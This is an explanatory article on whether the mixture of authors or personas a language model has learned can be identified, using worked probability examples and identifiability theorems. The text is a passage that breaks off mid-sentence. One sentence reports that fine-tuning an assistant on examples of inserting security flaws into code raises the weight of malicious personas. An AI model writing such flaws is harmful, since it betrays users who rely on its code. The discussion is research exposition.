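# Non-identifiability of the author mixture a language model has learned

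## What it means to call a language model a mixture of authors

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers fit those probabilities to an enormous collection of books, articles, forum posts and computer code written by many people. The resulting model is often described as a mixture of authors. In this description, the text so far makes some authors more likely than others, and the model's prediction is a weighted average of the probabilities each author would give the next token.

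If that is right, an outside observer still might not be able to tell which humans the model imitates or how much weight each one has. The observer sees only the model's predictions, and different lists of humans and weights might fit them equally well.

### Next tokens and whole documents

Take a model that gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token of a document, gives "cat" 0.02 after "The", and gives "sat" 0.05 after "The cat". The chance that a document sampled from the model begins "The cat sat" is the product, 0.0001. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

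$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Multiplying the next-token probabilities up to a special end-of-text token gives the probability of a complete document, and these probabilities together form the model's document distribution. Division recovers the next-token probabilities. For example, the probability of "sat" after "The cat" is the probability that a document begins "The cat sat" divided by the probability that it begins "The cat". The next-token probabilities and the document distribution therefore determine each other. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds the technical condition that the model must eventually stop writing with probability one. Otherwise some of the probability goes to texts that never end.

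The document distribution and the full set of next-token probabilities therefore contain the same information about authors.

When people call a language model a mixture of authors, they are describing the distribution the model has learned, which is not simply the training documents sorted by who wrote them. Aboulalaâ complains that expositions tend to use one letter for this distribution and two others: the true distribution of text in a language, which nobody knows, and the distribution of the training corpus, which is just a tally of its documents. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the corpus as probable as possible, but a perfect copy of the tally would be useless, since it gives probability zero to every document that nobody has yet written. The learned distribution gives new documents nonzero probability because the network treats contexts with similar continuations alike.

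### The mixture formula

Authors come in through a story about where documents come from. Chance picks an author $s$ with probability $w_s$, and that author then writes the whole document, following a distribution $p_s$ of their own. The reader sees the text and not the author. The probability of a text is then a sum over everyone who might have written it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_s w_s\,p_s(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

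The distributions $p_s$ are the components of the mixture and the numbers $w_s$ are their prior weights. To get the next-token prediction, divide the probability of the text with one more token by the probability of the text without it:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_s w_s(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;p_s(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

$$w_s(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{w_s\,p_s(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\sum_r w_r\,p_r(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

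The last line is Bayes' rule. An author's weight after some text is their prior weight times the probability that they would have produced that text, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Weight therefore shifts toward authors who were more likely to produce the text.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) and online essays from 2022 and 2023 that described language models as "simulators" of people and situations introduced this picture. Andreas imagines a population of agents, each with beliefs and desires, who form intentions and write accordingly. A language model is then a smoothed version of the distribution of their text. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes "The best evidence that rutabegas are" and then happens to choose "sentient". Few authors believe this, but those who do now have most of the weight in the mixture, and a plausible continuation has to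 fit whatever else such a person is likely to believe. The weight shifted to these authors only because the model happened to choose that token.

Calling $s$ an author is an interpretation, since the algebra does not require $s$ to be a person. It could equally stand for a topic, a genre or a website. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the same two-step process with a hidden "context" in place of the author.

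*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) studies transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained on sequences generated in two steps, first a hidden source and then data from that source. For such data, the predictions that minimise the training loss are exactly the Bayesian mixture predictions above. A real network only approximates them, because its size, data and optimisation are limited. With web text there is a further gap, because nobody arranged for it to be generated in two steps. Andreas concedes that some of it has no communicative intention behind it and that automated processes produced some of the rest.

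### A worked example

The smallest useful example, from Corielli's *The Need for an External Observer* (2026), has two sources and two tokens, 0 and 1. One source always writes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. The other chooses each token by a fair coin flip. Suppose that each source is equally likely to be chosen at the start, that the chosen source writes the entire text, and that the first token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either source. The first token then gives no evidence about which source was chosen.

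If the alternator has weight $\pi$, the probability that the next token differs from the last one is $\pi\cdot 1+(1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac12=(1+\pi)/2$. At the start $\pi=\tfrac12$, so this probability is 3/4. If the token does differ, the odds in favour of the alternator double, because a differing token has probability 1 under the alternator and 1/2 under the coin. The odds double again with each further alternation.

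| Text so far | Weight of the alternator | Weight of the coin | Probability that the next token differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 01011 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The alternator never writes the same token twice in a row, so it could not have written 01011. Its weight therefore drops to zero and stays there, even if the rest of the text alternates perfectly.

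We can also use the table to check the claim that next-token and document probabilities carry the same information. Multiplying the predictions along 0101 gives 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 = 9/32. Adding the two sources' shares, 1/2 × 1/2 for the alternator and 1/2 × 1/16 for the coin, also gives 9/32.

In Corielli's version, the source can change from one token to the next. It stays the same with probability $\rho$, so after a repeat the alternator's weight for the following token is $1-\rho$ rather than zero. This is arguably closer to real documents, since a forum thread changes authors from post to post and an article may quote three people in a paragraph. Assuming one author per text is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

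Corielli uses the example mainly to show how an ideal predictor can mislead. One time in eight, a fair coin will alternate three times running. The predictor then puts 8/9 of the weight on the alternator and expects another alternation with probability 17/18, while the true chance is 1/2. Nothing has gone wrong in training, and a bigger network would do no better, because the text doesn't contain enough information to tell which source produced it. So even when the possible sources are known in advance, a weight measures how strongly the text points to a source, not whether that source wrote it.

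### Identifiability

In the example, the two sources were given. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so an investigator would have to infer the components and weights from the distribution. Any choice of components and weights that reproduces the distribution is a decomposition of it. The components and weights are identifiable if the distribution has only one decomposition, apart from relabeling the components.

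As *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) explains, the question of identifiability is usually whether the parameters could be recovered, even in principle, if we knew the exact distribution of what is observed. This is a separate problem from having too little data. If two decompositions predict the same texts with exactly the same probabilities, no amount of further text will tell them apart.

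Labels are allowed to differ because they carry no information. Swapping the names "source 1" and "source 2" between the coin and the alternator doesn't change the text, and a mixture of five components can be labelled in 120 ways. Statisticians worry about decompositions that differ in more than their labels, with different components in different proportions, and a document distribution has many of those unless one restricts what may count as an author. The same concern arises for other kinds of hidden variables. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) investigates whether next-token prediction can recover the concepts behind a text, and there too the aim is recovery up to a class of equivalent answers.

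### Authors, characters and assistants

So far "author" has meant whoever wrote the text, but much of what people find striking in language models involves characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a short story, completed by a model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to track what Linda knows and what David wants. It also has to track the implied author, who knows both and has decided how the story should go. This author may be nothing like either character. The broader term "persona" covers any speaker or character, real or fictional, that a model can imitate.

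A decomposition into personas is therefore not a decomposition into humans. Hamlet is a fictional character and wrote none of the text a model learns from. If a model can speak as Hamlet, it learned to do so from text written by humans, including Shakespeare and four centuries of critics, parodists and students.

There is a similar distinction between a base model, trained only to predict text, and the assistants that most people use. To make an assistant, a developer fine-tunes a base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, mostly conversations between a user and a helpful "Assistant". Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" only for the character in these conversations and "AI assistant" for the whole system that a company deploys. A base model can produce the character without fine-tuning. In one early system, placing fourteen sample conversations before the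 user's request was enough to make helpful replies the most likely continuation. The sample conversations were a deliberate use of the reweighting in the mixture formula.

The persona selection model, which the three researchers published at the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, extends this idea to fine-tuning. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The components are now personas, and training examples shift their weights in the mixture much as text in the prompt does. If the examples show the Assistant inserting security flaws into code, personas that would do so gain weight, including malicious ones as well as merely sarcastic ones. Marks and colleagues do not claim the underlying idea as their own, and they cite Andreas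 and the simulator essays among its sources. They support it with results from fine-tuning and from studies of networks' internal workings, but are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, distinguishes the personas from the system that produces them, which "may or may not be human-like in its own right".

The mixture formula is easier to justify for a base model, which is trained to match human writing. In fine-tuning, developers deliberately move the model's distribution away from what people wrote. It is a further hypothesis that this only changes the weights on components the mixture already had.

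### Three questions in one

"Which humans does a language model imitate?" can mean three things: who wrote its training text, which components make up its learned distribution and in what proportions, or whether the network uses any internal representation of a particular source when it makes a prediction. The answers can differ, but people conflate the questions, partly because the answers agree in simple cases. For example, they agree fairly well for a toy encyclopedia that Andreas built from three known types of author.

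Experiments with artificial data show that the components a network learns can differ from the sources of its training data. Suppose a researcher fills several urns with coloured balls in various proportions and makes each training sequence by choosing one urn and drawing from it repeatedly. The best possible predictor for this data is a mixture of exactly those urns. With few urns, the trained network's predictions resemble that mixture. As the number of urns grows, they come to resemble a mixture over all possible proportions, most of which no training urn had, even though this predictor is worse on the training distribution. Aswadi and colleagues review earlier reports of this switch and reproduce it in three kinds of artificial data. If something similar happens with human writing, a model trained on the writing of millions of people may have learned a range of possible writers without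 giving the actual ones any special weight.

The components of the distribution also need not correspond to anything in the network's workings. In the example of the alternator and the coin, one program for predicting the next token could store two weights and update them by Bayes' rule. Another could count the alternations so far, $k$, and output $(2^{k+1}+1)/(2^{k+1}+2)$ as the probability of one more, switching permanently to 1/2 once a token repeats. The two programs make identical predictions on every text. The counting program has no variable for either source, although someone who knew the set-up could calculate the weights from its count. It stores a predictive state, meaning everything in the text so far that bears on what comes next. Whether this amounts to representing the alternator is open to dispute.

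Transformers raise the same difficulty. Fortini (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, points out that networks of the kind Aswadi and colleagues study output a prediction in one pass and never explicitly represent the posterior weights behind it. An investigator who reports such weights has reconstructed them. A related problem is whether a feature found inside one network must also exist in every other network with the same predictions. *All or None* examines this for certain geometric regularities in how networks encode words. If the feature need not exist in every such network, two models could assign the same probability to every document and still differ in whether anything inside them corresponds to an author.

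## How one distribution splits into many sets of authors

Suppose a language model assigns "City" and "United" a probability of one half each after the words "The best football team in Manchester is". This prediction could come from a mixture of two authors with weight 1/2 each, a City fan who always writes "City" and a United fan who always writes "United". It could also come from a single author who has no preference and flips a coin. A third possibility is a mixture of a City fan who writes "City" nine times in ten, with weight 1/5, and a lukewarm United fan who writes "City" four times in ten, with weight 4/5.

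In general, if one author writes "City" with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, the weight $w$ of the first author has to satisfy

$$wa+(1-w)b=\tfrac12$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. Any $a$ above one half and any $b$ below it will do, with $w=(\tfrac12-b)/(a-b)$.

Reading more of the text helps to tell these sets of authors apart, up to a point. A fan who has written "City" once will probably write it again, while the undecided author may flip the coin again. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives an example of two agents who predict coin tosses. One believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other gives probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Before the first toss, both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first agent gives five tails in a row a probability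 of 1/243, while the second still gives it 1/3.

But the longer text rules out only an author who decides afresh at every toss. A single author might decide once, before starting, to write heads throughout with probability 2/3 or tails throughout with probability 1/3. This author produces each text with the same probability as a mixture of a heads-writer with weight 2/3 and a tails-writer with weight 1/3. In the football case, this would be someone who backs whichever team comes to mind first and sticks with it to the end of the document. We can't distinguish the single author from the mixture by extending the text, because the document distribution already covers complete documents. We could distinguish them if we had several documents known to share an author.

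### Two decompositions that always exist

One decomposition of a model's document distribution $p$ has a single component, $p$ itself, with weight one. The only author is then a person who writes everything the model might write, in the same proportions.

At the other extreme there is one author for every possible text. The author of text $x$ writes $x$ and nothing else, and has weight $p(x)$:

$$p(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,\delta_x(y)$$

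Here $\delta_x(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is the text $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to the term with $x = y$, which is $p(y)$.

Both decompositions also give the right next-token predictions, because the document distribution determines those predictions. Both exist for any $p$, whether it comes from a large language model, an untrained network, or a table of random numbers that add up to one.

The single-author decomposition has caused trouble in practice. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) tried to split a trained model's answers to problems into the strategies behind them, such as bubble sort and merge sort for a sorting task. A hidden variable takes the place of the author. The part of their system that writes answers starts as a copy of the original model, so it already reproduces the right distribution without using the hidden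 variable. Standard training for hidden-variable models rewards only the fit to the answers, so ignoring the variable is already optimal. When they trained small Qwen2.5 models this way, the answers stayed valid but the hidden variable didn't correspond to the strategies.

### Merging, splitting and blending

Between the two extremes there are infinitely many other decompositions. Start with components $P_s$ and weights $w_s$. Choose new weights $v_j$ and a table of numbers $B_{js}$, none of them negative, in which every row adds up to one. The new authors are

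$$Q_j=\sum_s B_{js}P_s$$

New author $j$ sits down, picks an old author $s$ with probability $B_{js}$, and writes the whole document in that author's manner. If the new weights satisfy $vB=w$, which means that $\sum_j v_jB_{js}=w_s$ for every old author, the total distribution has not changed:

$$\sum_j v_jQ_j=\sum_s\Big(\sum_j v_jB_{js}\Big)P_s=\sum_s w_sP_s=p$$

Merging is the simplest case. Three authors with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become two if we merge the last two into one author with weight 0.5, who writes as the second author 60% of the time and as the third 40%. Splitting reverses this step, and it works on any author who isn't completely predictable. Blending spreads each old author over several new ones. If we start from one author per text, the formula gives every possible decomposition, because row $j$ of the table can then be any distribution over texts.

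Corielli's alternator and coin show how much this can change the weights. In the version where one source writes the whole text, with every text four tokens long, one alternative decomposition blends the two sources into two new authors. The first writes as the alternator with probability 3/4 and as the coin with probability 1/4, and the second has these probabilities swapped.

Another alternative replaces the coin with an author that flips a fair coin but discards any perfectly alternating text and starts again. This mixture comes from splitting the original coin into its sixteen possible texts and assigning the two alternating ones to the alternator, whose weight rises from 1/2 to 9/16.

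| Authors | Weight of the first author at the start | After 010 | After 0101 | Probability that the token after 010 differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator, coin | 1/2 | 4/5 | 8/9 | 9/10 |
| Mostly alternator, mostly coin | 1/2 | 13/20 | 25/36 | 9/10 |
| Alternator, fussy coin | 9/16 | 9/10 | 1 | 9/10 |
| Writer of 0101, fifteen other writers of one text each | 9/32 | 9/10 | 1 | 9/10 |
| One author of everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9/10 |

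The last column never changes, and neither would any other prediction, but the weights do. After 0101, an investigator who assumes an ordinary coin still has some doubt that the alternator wrote it, while one who assumes the fussy coin is certain that it did. More samples from the model can't settle which investigator is right.

*Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this ambiguity to try to let a phone keyboard's server adapt to its users without learning who they are. On book reviews by 1,435 Amazon customers, adding the customer's ID raised the accuracy of predicted ratings by 3.94% on average. But a fixed personal code would identify its owner, so each phone draws a fresh random code from its own private distribution, and the server sees only the mixture of everyone's codes.

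If the private distributions are Beta distributions, a standard family on the numbers from 0 to 1, that mixture has more than one decomposition. For example, codes spread evenly over the interval could come from one user who draws evenly, or from two equally weighted users with densities $2x$ and $2(1-x)$. This ambiguity depends on the choice of family and protects only the codes. The text that a phone uploads with them may still identify its writer.

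### Nardo's preferred decomposition problem

The best-known statement of the difficulty for language models is in Cleo Nardo's online essay *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023). Nardo makes the mixture formula the core of what the essay calls LLM Simulator Theory. The components are "premises", which are whole text-generating processes that may each contain several characters. In Remark 10, Nardo points out that the formula holds trivially, because the two extreme decompositions always exist.

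The essay's example is the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose the model's continuations are distributed like a mixture of a fair coin with weight 0.9, a coin that always lands heads with weight 0.05, and one that always lands tails with weight 0.05. (The weights printed in the essay aren't quite consistent, and these are the consistent ones.) Each sequence then has probability $0.9\times2^{-100}$, except that all-heads and all-tails have an extra 0.05 each.

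The natural reading is three coins, but the same probabilities also fit a single coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, or $2^{100}$ processes (roughly $10^{30}$) that each print one fixed sequence. After five heads in a row, the three-coin reading gives the all-heads coin a weight of 0.64 and the next head a probability of 0.82. With one process per sequence, the all-heads process also has a weight of about 0.64, and the rest is spread evenly over the other processes that begin with five heads. Half of those continue with a head, so the probability of another head is again 0.82.

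Nardo concludes that the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary". Calling a model a mixture of premises without specifying which ones makes the theory ill-defined. If any premises will do, the theory is trivial because it is true of every model. If someone simply picks a favourite set, it is arbitrary. The model's probabilities are equally compatible with different decompositions, but the theory requires a particular one, so it needs an additional principle to select it. Nardo thinks such a principle exists and looks for it in quantum mechanics.

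The triviality also affects how we should argue about such theories. In a discussion under another essay, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, Nardo separates the technical question of whether a particular model has the mixture form from the conceptual question of whether that would justify saying that it simulates the components. Nardo suggests that the answer to the technical question might differ between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But every model has the form if anything may count as a component, so the answer can differ only if we restrict the components.

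### Corners around points

The ambiguity can also be pictured geometrically. With a vocabulary of three words, "yes", "no" and "maybe", a prediction is three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in each word. A mixture of two authors lies on the line between their points, and a mixture of three lies inside the triangle their points form. A set of authors can explain a prediction if their points enclose it.

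Many sets of authors can produce the same distribution after one prompt, and even the distributions after several prompts need not determine the set. Suppose that the model's probabilities for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after one prompt, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) after another and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) after a third. To make the authors easier to identify, assume that each author answers in the same way whatever the prompt, and that prompts change only the weight given to each author.

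A mixture of three dogmatic authors, each of whom always answers with one particular word, can produce all three predictions. After the first prompt, the author who always answers "yes" has weight 0.6. Three milder authors, who give their favourite word with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, can produce the same predictions, but the one who favours "yes" then has weight 5/7 after that prompt. Three authors placed exactly on the three points also work, with a weight of 1 for the one who favours "yes". The corners of the triangle formed by the authors can move outwards to the edge of the big triangle or inwards until they touch the points.

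Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, study this geometry for a simpler text model, in which each document is a point given by its word frequencies and the topics are the corners of a shape that encloses the points. Even with the number of topics fixed in advance, they find that the topics are almost always impossible to identify without further constraints. Choosing the smallest enclosing shape, as the most economical explanation, doesn't always single out one set of topics, because different shapes can tie for smallest. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a small square, the smallest triangles around them have twice the area of the square, and there are infinitely many such triangles. The smallest shape is unique only if the points are spread out in the right way.

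Authors are harder to identify than topics, because nobody knows how many there are and a real person's answers depend on the prompt. A complete document distribution is in effect a single point in a space with one dimension for every possible text. Any set of author distributions that surrounds this point can be mixed to produce it.

### Sensible sets of authors also compete

Even if we discard implausible decompositions, such as the fussy coin or the $10^{30}$ single-minded writers, more than one sensible decomposition can remain. For example, we could replace Nardo's three coins with two people: an honest tosser with weight 0.9, and a cheat with weight 0.1 who owns a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin and picks one at random. Both explanations are short and believable, but one has three sources and the other has two.

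With real text the rivals multiply, because any rule for sorting texts produces a set of authors. Let $r(k\mid x)$ be the probability that the rule puts text $x$ in group $k$. Then take

$$w_k=\sum_x r(k\mid x)\,p(x),\qquad P_k(x)=\frac{r(k\mid x)\,p(x)}{w_k}$$

For each text $x$, the group probabilities add up to one, so the products $w_kP_k(x)$ add up to $p(x)$. The rule can sort texts by apparent profession, genre, mood or decade, and it applies equally well to the distribution a model has learned and to its training documents.

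The Blog Authorship Corpus, a much-used research collection, shows how many such rules can suit the same text. As *Text2Gender* (2023) describes it, it contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people, gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. Each blog has a label for its writer's gender and age, and many have one for industry and astrological sign. Researchers have cut it up in different ways:

- *PersonalBench* (2026), a test of how well language models imitate individuals, treats each blogger as a separate author. It uses 50 of them, whose average sentence length ranges from 8.4 to 24.1 words.
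- *A Multiplicative Model for Learning Distributed Text-Based Attribute Representations* (2014) trained a language model on the less prolific bloggers, with 234 combinations of age, gender and industry in place of individual names. Its features largely set teenage bloggers apart from the rest, though the model had received their ages as input.

Both choices are valid. Splitting by person is useful for imitating someone, and splitting by age and job for studying how groups write. One person could be split further, since someone who writes cheerfully in June and grieves in November could count as two authors. The posts run from 1999 to 2004 and include journals, opinion pieces and fiction, so they could also be split by period or genre. Splitting by star sign would presumably yield twelve nearly identical authors, but they would still combine into the same overall distribution.

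Different ways of splitting a corpus can be about equally useful for training, so usefulness may not identify a single best split. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a large web corpus into 24 topics, such as health or history, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or question-and-answer forums. The two sortings are nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A third sorting, by automatic clustering, was closer to topic than to format. They then used each sorting to rebalance the training data of a small model. Average accuracy over nine tests rose from 51.6% to 53.7% with topics, 53.4% with formats and 53.2% with clusters. Using topics and formats together raised it to 54.6%, which suggests that each captures something real.

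The distribution doesn't fix the number of components either. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, built language models that are mixtures. They divided a corpus into clusters, trained a separate network on each, and averaged the networks' predictions with weights that depend on the text so far. They tried from 2 to 128 clusters. With equal training compute, the mixtures predicted held-out text better than a single network. The best number of clusters grew with the amount of training, reaching 16 at the largest amount they tested. The models have slightly different distributions, so they aren't exact rivals in the sense of the formula above. But because the best number depends on the amount of training, it is hard to read 16 as the number of kinds of writer on the web.

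Each sensible choice therefore rests on something the distribution doesn't contain. Splitting by person requires records of who posted what. Preferring few authors or simple ones requires a measure of simplicity and a reason to think the true authors are simple by that measure. Altabaa and Lafferty had to supply such a preference. Their modified training puts extra weight on the tokens the original model predicts least well, where a choice of strategy is likely to show. On six kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems, this training recovered the known strategies fairly well without using their labels during training.

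Their theoretical analysis also describes how the search can fail. If the method rewards only information about the answer and does not penalize complexity, it can favor a division by length or formatting over the division by strategy, because the former may give more information about which tokens will appear. A hidden label can also change its meaning from prompt to prompt and remain just as informative. If the labels are authors, "author 7" could be a doctor whenever the question is medical and a lawyer whenever it is legal. Only a preference for labels that keep their meaning rules this out, and the investigator again has to supply that preference.

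## When the authors could be recovered from text alone

Restricting how an author may write can make a decomposition unique. The most common restriction is that each author has fixed habits and writes every sentence independently of the ones before it. This rules out both trivial decompositions. An author who always produces the same varied text isn't choosing each sentence independently. If a single author writes everything, the opening sentences help a good deal in predicting the later ones, so the sentences aren't independent either.

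Under this assumption, statisticians know how long the documents must be before only one set of authors fits them. The documents often don't need to be very long, and most of the difficulty is with the assumption itself.

### Two authors and two kinds of sentence

Suppose every sentence is of type $a$ or type $b$, say a statement or a question. The chance that an author's sentence is of type $a$ then describes that author completely. Mixture 1 has two equally weighted authors, with chances 0.2 and 0.8. Mixture 2 has one author with weight 0.36 and chance 0.1, and another with weight 0.64 and chance 0.725.

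The probability that a document begins with $a$ is the weighted average of the chances, which is 0.5 in both mixtures. The probability that it begins with $aa$ is the weighted average of the squared chances:

$$0.5\times0.2^2+0.5\times0.8^2=0.34,\qquad 0.36\times0.1^2+0.64\times0.725^2=0.34$$

Both mixtures therefore give probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 to another $a$ after one $a$. They also give the same probabilities to $ab$ and $ba$ (0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16 each) and to $bb$, so no text of one or two sentences can distinguish them. Infinitely many other pairs of authors fit just as well. For any $p$ from 0 to 0.32, an author whose chance of writing $a$ is $p$ can be paired with one whose chance is $0.5+0.09/(0.5-p)$, given suitable weights.

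Longer texts do separate them. The last column of the table is for a mixture of three authors with weights 0.28125, 0.4375 and 0.28125 and chances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Document begins with | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Three authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aa | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| aaa | 0.26 | 0.244 | 0.26 |
| aaaa | 0.2056 | 0.1769 | 0.2119 |

With three sentences, an investigator who knows that there are two authors can solve for them. Write $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ for the probabilities of $a$, $aa$ and $aaa$. If the unknown chances are $p$ and $q$, both of them satisfy $z^2=sz-t$, where $s=p+q$ and $t=pq$. Averaging this equation over the authors, and then doing the same after multiplying it by $z$, gives

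$$m_2=s\,m_1-t,\qquad m_3=s\,m_2-t\,m_1$$

Mixture 1's probabilities give $s=1$ and $t=0.16$, and the only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.2 and 0.8. The weights follow from $m_1=0.5$.

If the investigator is wrong about the number of authors, this calculation still returns an answer. The three-author mixture agrees with Mixture 1 on every text of up to three sentences, so the same equations would give two authors with chances 0.2 and 0.8, neither of whom exists.

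Once documents have four sentences, no other set of independent writers matches Mixture 1, however many writers it contains. The proof uses the average of $(p-0.2)^2(p-0.8)^2$ over the authors, where $p$ is each author's chance. Multiplied out, this expression has no power of $p$ above the fourth, so the investigator can calculate its average from the probabilities of $a$, $aa$, $aaa$ and $aaaa$. The average is zero for Mixture 1. Any author with positive weight and a chance other than 0.2 or 0.8 would make it positive, because no author can contribute a negative amount. For the three-author mixture it is 0.0063, which is exactly the gap in the last row of the table.

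### Any number of authors

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved the general version for observations that come in groups, where each group consists of independent draws from one unseen source. If there are $m$ sources, groups of $2m-1$ observations are always enough to exclude every other mixture of $m$ or fewer sources. The bound can't be lowered, because for every $m$, groups of $2m-2$ fail to identify some mixture. Mixtures 1 and 2 illustrate the failure for $m=2$. The theorem holds whatever the sources' distributions are, so an observation can be a word, a sentence or an entire document.

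Counting unknowns makes the number plausible when there are only two kinds of sentence. A mixture of $m$ authors has $m$ chances and $m-1$ free weights, or $2m-1$ unknowns. The order of independent sentences doesn't matter, so the distribution of texts of $n$ sentences is determined by the probabilities of the $n+1$ possible counts of $a$. These probabilities sum to 1, so only $n$ of them are free.

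Ruling out rival sets of more than $m$ authors takes one more observation, $2m$ in all, as Nguyen and Wei (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*. An investigator who finds a set of $m$ authors that exactly reproduces the distribution of texts of $2m$ sentences does not need to have known $m$ beforehand, because no other finite set of independent writers reproduces that distribution.

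For 100 authors the basic bound is 199 sentences, and for a million it is nearly two million. These are worst cases. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, showed that much shorter groups will do if the authors differ in enough ways. Suppose that any $k$ of the authors are linearly independent, meaning that no author's distribution among those $k$ is a sum of multiples, positive or negative, of the others'. Groups of $n$ observations are then enough whenever

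$$n\ge\frac{2m-1}{k-1}$$

With two kinds of sentence, $k$ can't exceed 2, and the formula gives $2m-1$ again. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $k$ could be as high as 10,000, in which case a million authors who drew their words independently could be recovered from documents of 201 words. If all $m$ authors are linearly independent, three observations per group are enough to identify them, and four are enough to rule out every other mixture, however many authors it has.

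Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also point out that distributions picked at random from a continuous range are linearly independent with probability one, as long as there are no more distributions than words in the vocabulary. But the distributions of people who write in the same language are far from random. These people use common words at similar rates, so their distributions may be close to linearly dependent. The theorems also assume that we know the distribution of texts exactly. In the worked example, an error of 0.0063 in the probability of one four-sentence text would be enough to make two authors hard to distinguish from three.

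### Texts without end

However long the documents are, some mixture has too many authors for the bound. De Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, covers all of them at once, but it needs documents that never end. Call a sequence exchangeable if shuffling any finite number of its terms leaves its probability unchanged. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of independent coin flips, and exactly one distribution over the coins' chances produces it:

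$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{n}Q_p(x_i)\,d\mu(p)\quad\text{for every }n$$

Here $Q_p$ is a coin that gives 1 with probability $p$, and $\mu$ is the distribution over values of $p$. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem from two outcomes to very general sets of outcomes, such as words or sentences.

Their proof also explains the uniqueness in terms of corners, the distributions that aren't mixtures of any others. The corners of the set of all distributions over texts are the authors who each write one fixed text, while the corners of the set of exchangeable distributions are the independent writers. Restricting the kind of author therefore replaces the first set of corners with the second. A blend of two different independent writers is no longer an allowed author, because its sentences give evidence about one another.

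The theorem can give a continuous range of writers instead of a list of people. Suppose a predictor has seen $n$ sentences, $k$ of them of type $a$, and gives the next one probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being $a$. Its predictions are exchangeable, and the unique $\mu$ is uniform over writers' probabilities of producing type $a$, from 0 to 1. The mixture therefore includes every possible independent writer, each with zero weight.

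Documents are finite, and the theorem can fail for finite sequences. In an example that Gavalakis and colleagues take from the statistician Persi Diaconis, two-sentence documents are $ab$ or $ba$, half the time each. Swapping the two sentences leaves these probabilities unchanged, but any mixture of independent writers would sometimes produce $aa$ or $bb$. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) shows that a formula of the same form still holds if some weights can be negative. In this case, we could give weight 2 to an author who writes $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, and weight −1/2 each to an author who always writes $a$ and one who always writes $b$. These weights give the correct probability for every document, but they can't be the chances of picking each author, because probabilities can't be negative.

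The failure shrinks as the document grows. If a document of $n$ sentences is exchangeable, some mixture of independent writers gives every event in its first $k$ sentences a probability within $k(k-1)/2n$ of the true one. For the first four sentences of a hundred-sentence document, this bound is 0.06. Mixture 1 and the three authors differ by at most about 0.05 on any such event, so an approximation only guaranteed to within 0.06 can't distinguish them.

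### Different features and signature words

The observations from one author can be of different kinds. An investigator could record whether a document uses British spelling, whether it mentions football and whether it contains a semicolon. If these features are independent once we know the author, a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal applies. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes used it to derive conditions under which a wide range of mixtures are identifiable.

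For each feature, make a table with one row per author, giving the probabilities of the feature's possible values. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. With $r$ authors and three features, the mixture is identifiable if
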